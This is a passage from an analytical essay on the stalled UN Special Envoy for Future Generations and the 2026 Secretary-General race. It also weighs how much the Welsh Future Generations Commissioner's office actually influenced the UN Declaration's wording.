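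Adam Day wrote in United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* that a budget committee led by member states rejected the Special Envoy post in June 2025. Guterres had reaffirmed at the Hamburg conference that month that the post was a priority. The revised budget for 2026 left it out. That budget was 15.1 per cent smaller than the 2025 budget and had 18.8 per cent fewer posts, according to a United Nations press release.

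UN officials completed the envoy's terms of reference, which were due by 31 July 2025. Campaigners who quote the terms list three tasks: helping states apply the Declaration, connecting it to other negotiations, and getting UN bodies to act on it. Their list doesn't include speaking for future generations, which came first in the 2023 brief.

The United Nations now says the appointment is "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States", citing its finances and reform efforts, including UN80. This leaves member states to make a decision that was legally Guterres's. Without their money, though, he would have had to find other funding or give the job to someone already on the payroll.

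### Should the UN appoint an envoy now?

Day argues that the budget cuts are a reason to appoint an envoy. In his view, UN80 started from the need to save 20 per cent and gave states no idea of what a smaller UN should be for. An envoy could begin with the biggest risks facing future generations and help states decide which of the UN's many tasks to keep. Cutting disaster response, for example, might save money this year but cost far more later.

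The disaster example is a good one, because diplomats negotiating a one-year budget have little reason to care about costs that arrive decades later. But Day concedes that an envoy could not directly influence the budget process, through which states would make the cuts. He also wants the envoy to speak up for small countries and young people, who feel left out of UN80. Their complaint is fair, but unlike future generations, they can make it themselves. His argument is also dated. He was writing in October 2025, when a General Assembly working group was due to report on the UN80 proposals by March 2026, and an envoy appointed now would miss much of that debate.

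The School of International Futures made a different case in its open letter *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, published on the Declaration's anniversary in 2025. The signatories, who included Howe and Walker, wanted an envoy that year, paid for by philanthropists. They argued that states would not make meaningful progress before the 2028 review without someone to lead the work. This argument is more practical than Day's, since the review has a date and no senior official currently works on the Declaration full-time. But they overstated the evidence when they called the growing number of national representatives "real proof" of the value of such leadership. Many signatories hold or promote such posts, and even the Welsh office has never had a full evaluation.

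Private funding would solve the budget problem, but an envoy who depended on a few foundations would have reason to favour the long-term problems those foundations care about. Governments that disliked the envoy's advice could also dismiss it as the donors' opinion. Long, unconditional grants from several donors would help, though not much with states that never wanted the post.

Cost is a fairly weak reason to refuse, however. The UN's special envoy to combat Islamophobia offers a rough comparison. The Secretariat estimated that this mandate would cost about $870,000 in 2025, with an existing senior official doubling as envoy, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Urge Swift Funding Approval to Launch Special Envoy Mandate*. States later approved $774,200 for measures to combat Islamophobia, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session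 amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*. A similar sum would take about two cents of every $100 in the revised 2026 budget. The important difference is that the General Assembly had asked for the Islamophobia envoy, so states can evidently fund an envoy when they want one.

The next Secretary-General could copy that arrangement by giving the future generations title to an existing official. This would be cheap, but the envoy would be part-time and might have to criticise the projects of colleagues whose help they also need.

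A better objection is that the envoy would overlap with existing bodies. The United Nations policy brief mentions a Futures Lab network, a strategic foresight network, a scientific advisory mechanism and a group of 16 UN bodies working on "duties to the future". Another office producing forecasts and assessments might add little. But these groups mostly inform and advise, and none has the job of objecting in negotiations on behalf of people who don't exist yet. The objection therefore applies more to the envoy's research than to the envoy's advocacy, which the terms of reference seem to play down.

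People who want more for future generations also have a case against the post. States could point to a powerless envoy as proof that they had acted, and then change nothing. Howe said that the threat of a review sometimes got results in Wales, and the envoy could make no such threat. But states that would not endorse a weak envoy were never going to accept a strong one, so the realistic alternative is no envoy. At this price, a weak envoy is probably worth trying, provided the Secretary-General wants one.

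There is a good reason to wait for Guterres's successor. An envoy appointed in his last weeks would soon be working for someone who had not chosen them and might not want the post to exist. Waiting for the UN's finances to recover is much riskier, since it could easily leave the UN without an envoy before the 2028 review.

### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. In early December he still had no successor, and the post of envoy was still empty. A candidate for secretary-general needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and no veto from its five permanent members, to win its recommendation. The General Assembly then makes the appointment. In the council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the four came from permanent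 members, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and five against, but only one of the five was from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) also reports speculation among diplomats that an under-secretary-general could run the UN as a caretaker if the council misses the deadline. A caretaker would have little reason to fill a new post that states have refused to fund.

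No successor has been chosen, so nobody can yet say what the next Secretary-General will do about the envoy. Grynspan praised the UN Charter's promise to save future generations "from the scourge of war" when she presented her candidacy to the General Assembly, according to NBC Namibia. Candidates can be expected to praise the Charter, and her remark does not commit her to anything on the envoy.

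## What the Welsh office contributed to the UN texts

Two days after states adopted the Declaration, the Welsh office announced that Wales' law had "inspired an historic commitment by global leaders". The announcement, *Wales celebrates landmark moment as the UN Adopts Declaration on Future Generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2024), also called the Declaration a "critical outcome" of the office's work with the UN since 2019. In the *Future Generations Report 2025* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025), Walker counted "even a United Nations declaration" among the changes that the Welsh Act had helped to drive. A guide from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025) makes a more modest claim, welcoming the UN's proposals for a declaration and an envoy as an approach the office had "advocated for many years".

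Wales could have inspired the Declaration just by having a commissioner, if UN officials saw the post and concluded that such a role was possible. The office shaped the Declaration only if it changed what those officials proposed or what states agreed to, which is much harder to show.

### What Nikhil Seth said in 2015

The office often quotes the saying "what Wales is doing today, the world will do tomorrow", which it credited to "the UN" in its 2024 announcement. The speaker was Nikhil Seth, then the UN's director for sustainable development, who visited Wales in 2015 around the time the Welsh Act became law. An older web page by the commissioner, *Promoting Wales to the World*, and the economist Calvin Jones's *From Despair to Where?* both give a longer version: "We hope that what Wales is doing today the world will do tomorrow."

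The version without "We hope" is just as old, though. The Oxford Martin School used it as a headline two days after the Act received royal assent (*“What Wales is doing today the world will do tomorrow” United Nations*, 2015). A slide by Weatherup (2016), a Welsh Government official, also omits "We hope" and dates the remark to 30 April 2015. Seth probably did say "We hope", because people who turn a remark into a slogan usually cut words rather than add them.

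Either way, Seth was one official politely praising a new law, nine years before the Declaration. According to Sustainable Brands' *Can a Country Become a Sustainable Brand?*, he also said the Act captured the essence of two decades of UN work on sustainable development. He was right to give the UN some of the credit, because the Act's sustainable development principle comes from a UN commission's 1987 report, so even if UN officials later borrowed it from Wales, the idea was originally the UN's.

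### Howe's contacts with the UN

In 2019, Wales produced a supplement to the UK's voluntary national review, a state's report to the UN on its progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. The office dates its work with the UN from that year, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2023) listed the supplement first among the ways the office had helped the UN and its members to understand future generations. The supplement may have made the Welsh Act better known at the UN. But Guterres did not cite it in Our Common Agenda's paragraphs on future generations or in the 2023 policy brief, and a progress report is not an obvious source of ideas for reforming the UN.

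Howe's meetings probably mattered more. In a November 2021 press release, she said she had been advising the UN to build future generations into its own institutions. The release lists her contacts as the UN's climate envoy, its environment programme, UN Women and the office of its youth envoy. The list doesn't include the Secretary-General's executive office, whose staff worked on Our Common Agenda, although the youth envoy could have passed Howe's ideas on to them. Howe told Hirdaramani, in *The cause of future generations has made it to the world stage*, that her team had understood early on that Wales "had something quite unique to share", and had approached the youth envoy's office in particular.

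That month Howe also went to the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow and called on every country to pass a future generations act. Guterres had published Our Common Agenda two months earlier, so her call came too late to affect it. Her call does not seem to have affected the Declaration either, which does not ask states to pass such a law or to appoint a commissioner.

The best evidence in the press release is a statement by the youth envoy, Jayathma Wickramanayake, that the UN's vision for a Special Envoy was inspired by progress in "some countries around the world, including Wales". Her statement is significant because she was a serving UN official and credited Wales by name. But she was speaking in the Welsh office's own publicity, about the envoy and not the Declaration, and Wales was only one of her examples. Wales may have made the envoy look more practical, but the proposal was older than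 the Welsh Act, since Guterres had taken it over from Ban Ki-moon.

Some of the publicity went well beyond what Wickramanayake had said. Nation.Cymru's *UN announces plan to adopt Welsh approach on Future Generations legislation* (2021) was a lightly edited version of the press release, which mentioned no such plan. Howe was more careful in a 2022 article for AFED Magazine, calling the UN's proposals a step towards other countries adopting policies "akin to" the Welsh ones.

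### The Steven and Francuz paper

Howe also had an indirect route to Guterres's staff. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz, 2021), a paper written as a contribution to Our Common Agenda, thanks her as one of 11 outside experts. It also thanks members of the Secretary-General's executive office for discussions held while they were working on Our Common Agenda. The paper came out in November, two months after that report, but its arguments may have reached the drafters earlier.

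Those arguments do little to promote Wales as a model. Steven and Francuz write that national offices for future generations "have struggled to deliver on their ambitious mandates" and that governments have generally tolerated them only when they had little power. They complain that debates start with institutions instead of policies. They also point out that a few mostly rich countries make nearly all the policy for future generations, although 85 per cent of the people yet to be born this century will live in Africa or Asia. They think specialist offices should be "catalytic", prompting and helping ordinary institutions to think further ahead.

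The Welsh commissioner already works much like this, advising public bodies without being able to overrule them. The envoy that Guterres described in 2023 would work similarly. This similarity doesn't establish that the Welsh office influenced the envoy proposal through this paper, because the other experts included Edith Brown Weiss, the legal scholar whose work had inspired Malta's proposal for a guardian, and Alexandra Wandel of the World Future Council, which had campaigned for a UN high commissioner. Guterres also had a simpler reason to propose an envoy with few powers, because states were unlikely to accept any other kind.

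### The Network and the 2023 policy brief

In an annex to the 2023 policy brief, the United Nations says it consulted outside groups with experience of the subject. It names only one, the Network of Institutions for Future Generations, which Howe chaired until she left office in January 2023.

The Network had few active members. *Building Our Common Future* (Dirth and Kormann da Silva 2022), a review that the Welsh commissioner commissioned on the Network's behalf, lists ten members and potential members. Israel's office had closed, and four others, including Finland's committee, were inactive. One of the remaining five was a self-appointed Dutch ombudsperson. The review describes only Wales and Gibraltar as internationally active in supporting work at the UN. If UN officials consulted the Network, they were probably in large part consulting Howe.

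The policy brief also cites the review, which the Welsh office paid for, in two notes. One of them repeats almost word for word a sentence from the review about more than 100 African bodies that protect the environment and cultural heritage for "present and next generations". The review therefore supplied the UN with some text, but that text is in an endnote.

The review also incorrectly lists the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding. Anyone at the UN who relied on it would have overestimated the office's powers.

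### The Common Principles

The office came closest to drafting a UN text in February 2023, after Howe had left and before Walker started. Staff from eight UN bodies met for two days to write principles to guide the whole UN system's work on future generations. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023) lists only one outsider at the meeting, an unnamed "external expert" from the Welsh commissioner's office. The board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, endorsed the principles that May.

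Some wording from the Common Principles reached the Declaration, although the principles do not apply to states. Under the seventh principle, the UN should have a "future-oriented" culture, keep "systematically promoting long-term and intergenerational thinking" and develop skills such as "foresight and futures literacy". The co-facilitators put all three phrases into the zero draft of March 2024, and all three remain in the adopted Declaration.

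This is the best textual link between the Welsh office and the Declaration, but it is weak. The Welsh expert was one of at least nine people at the meeting, and the published account does not record who suggested what. UNESCO, which has promoted "futures literacy" for years, also had someone there and is the more likely source of that phrase. The passage is also about how the UN should run itself, not what states owe to future generations.

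### Where the definition came from

In a December 2023 submission to the UN on the Pact for the Future, the Welsh office suggested defining future generations as all those that "do not yet exist, are yet to come" and "will eventually inherit this planet". The UN's zero draft, published three months later, used exactly this definition. A reader of these two documents alone would conclude that Wales wrote it.

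But the co-facilitators had used the same words in their elements paper of September 2022, 15 months before the Welsh submission. Guterres quoted them in a note to his policy brief in March 2023. The Common Principles repeated them in May, with a footnote crediting the elements paper, and the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024) used them again in guidance in January 2024. The Welsh office was recommending wording the UN already used. That is a sensible way to lobby, since officials readily accept familiar phrases, but it isn't evidence that the office influenced the texts.

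In the first revision of the draft, the UN shortened the definition to generations that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This did not change the meaning, because generations that do not yet exist are still to come. The shorter wording stayed in the UN's August text and in the Declaration.

The definition in the elements paper may have originated in Wales, though nothing on record links it to the Welsh office. Brandt and Prasad drew on written submissions, and the office may have sent one.

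### The December 2023 submission

The definition was one of many requests. The table compares six of them with what Guterres had already proposed and with what states adopted.

| Welsh request | Already in a UN text? | In the adopted Declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of future generations | Yes, since the elements paper of 2022 | Yes, shortened |
| Special Envoy with 12 functions | Yes, with five functions in the 2023 brief | Proposal only noted, with one function |
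| Future generations commission | Yes, in the 2023 brief | No, one review meeting |
| Future generations report every five years | Similar: a five-yearly foresight and risk report in Our Common Agenda | No, one report on implementation |
| Global "maturity matrix" | Not in the 2023 brief | No |
| Assistant secretary-general for futures and foresight | Not in the 2023 brief | No, only general promises to use foresight |

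States accepted only the request that repeated the UN's own words. The most distinctively Welsh request was for a maturity matrix, a chart on which an organisation scores its own progress. The commissioner's office had designed one for Welsh public bodies and wanted a version for governments. It would have been cheap and voluntary, but states that had cut a standing forum down to a single meeting probably did not want to be measured in new ways.

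The five-yearly report is the one place where Wales might have had an influence that the table does not show. Wales publishes a report on future trends every five years, and in 2021 Guterres proposed a UN report at the same interval. The match may well be a coincidence, because five years is also the length of a Secretary-General's term and a common interval for official reports.

Two of the 12 functions for the envoy are to promote young people's participation in the UN and their enjoyment of human rights. This is somewhat inconsistent with the office's warning, in the same submission, against confusing future generations with young people, because doing so could leave today's young people solely responsible for the future. Guterres had given the same warning in his policy brief. An envoy with these functions would also have overlapped with the UN's youth office.

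The office also asked states to open the Pact with versions of the seven Welsh goals and to use the five ways of working "in all decision making". The Declaration has neither list. Its closest match to a Welsh goal is the commitment to preserve cultural diversity and languages. This may reflect Welsh influence, since none of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals is specifically about culture. But the co-facilitators' zero draft linked the commitment to the beliefs and rights of Indigenous Peoples, and many states had their own reasons to want it.

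### Walker's part in the drafting years

Walker had been commissioner for a year when states began negotiating the text in 2024. His officials had followed the UN's 2023 summit on the Sustainable Development Goals and reported on it in Wales, according to the Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations National Stakeholder Forum meetings*.

The commissioner's main attempt to influence the negotiations was a forum in Cardiff from 29 April to 1 May 2024, about a month after the declaration's zero draft. Participants agreed the commissioner's *Wales Protocol for Future Generations* (2024), which drew on consultations with more than 150 people from over 60 countries, run by the School of International Futures. The protocol called for "an ambitious Declaration for the rights of Future Generations" and a "well-resourced" envoy.

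The zero draft was fairly close to the Welsh position, and one of its options was to "encourage" Guterres to appoint an envoy. While Walker was lobbying for that position, states removed the rights of future generations from the text and weakened the wording on the envoy. He may have slowed these changes, but there is no sign that he did.

Walker was also in a poor position to stop it. Wales is not a member of the UN, so the UK negotiates on its behalf, and the UK was reportedly one of the states that objected to the August draft. At the summit in September, after negotiations had ended, Walker hosted an event with UNESCO-Bridges and shared platforms with the prime minister of Jamaica and with Guy Ryder, Guterres's policy chief, which was good publicity for Wales.

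Howe, by then an adviser, told Hirdaramani that she had helped the School of International Futures publish a handbook on putting the Declaration into practice. The handbook includes a way to judge how mature a government's long-term planning is. This sounds a lot like the Welsh maturity matrix, so that idea may have more influence in future outside the UN text than in it. The commissioner's office can take credit for the original matrix, but not for Howe's work after she left.

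### Wales as a working example

The office has a much better case when it says that Wales gave the UN an example. In paragraph 58 of Our Common Agenda, the UN's 2021 report, Guterres wrote that some countries had set up "committees for the future or future generations commissioners" to advise "governments and public bodies", and he suggested that other states do the same. He named no country, but his staff almost certainly had Wales in mind, because the description of commissioners fits it best. Hungary's official was an ombudsman and Israel's post no longer existed. Gibraltar had a commissioner with a longer title, but "public bodies" is the Welsh Act's term for the organisations it covers.

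Wales is less prominent in the 2023 policy brief. Its notes describe what the Hungarian ombudsman and the Finnish committee do, but include Wales only in a list of 16 names. A second list, of countries that build long-term thinking into their policymaking, includes Hungary, Finland, Jamaica and Singapore but not Wales. This is odd, because Wales was the main inspiration for the proposals. However, Guterres was writing for member states and may have preferred to use other member states as examples.

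Others were pressing for the same things. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023) called for a voice for future generations in the UN system and a forum to go with it. Guterres cited an earlier version, by Thomas Hale and others, to support his claim that present and future needs do not conflict. Because so many advocates were asking for similar institutions, it is difficult to say what any one of them achieved.

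The published record does not include what Howe said in her meetings or what Guterres's staff thought of it, and it cannot show what he would have proposed without the Welsh Act. He might well have proposed an envoy and a declaration anyway, since both ideas were older than the Act. But when Ban suggested an envoy in 2013, Israel had recently abolished its office and Hungary had demoted its own. Guterres could point to a Welsh commissioner who had been in office for five years, which must have made the idea easier to defend.
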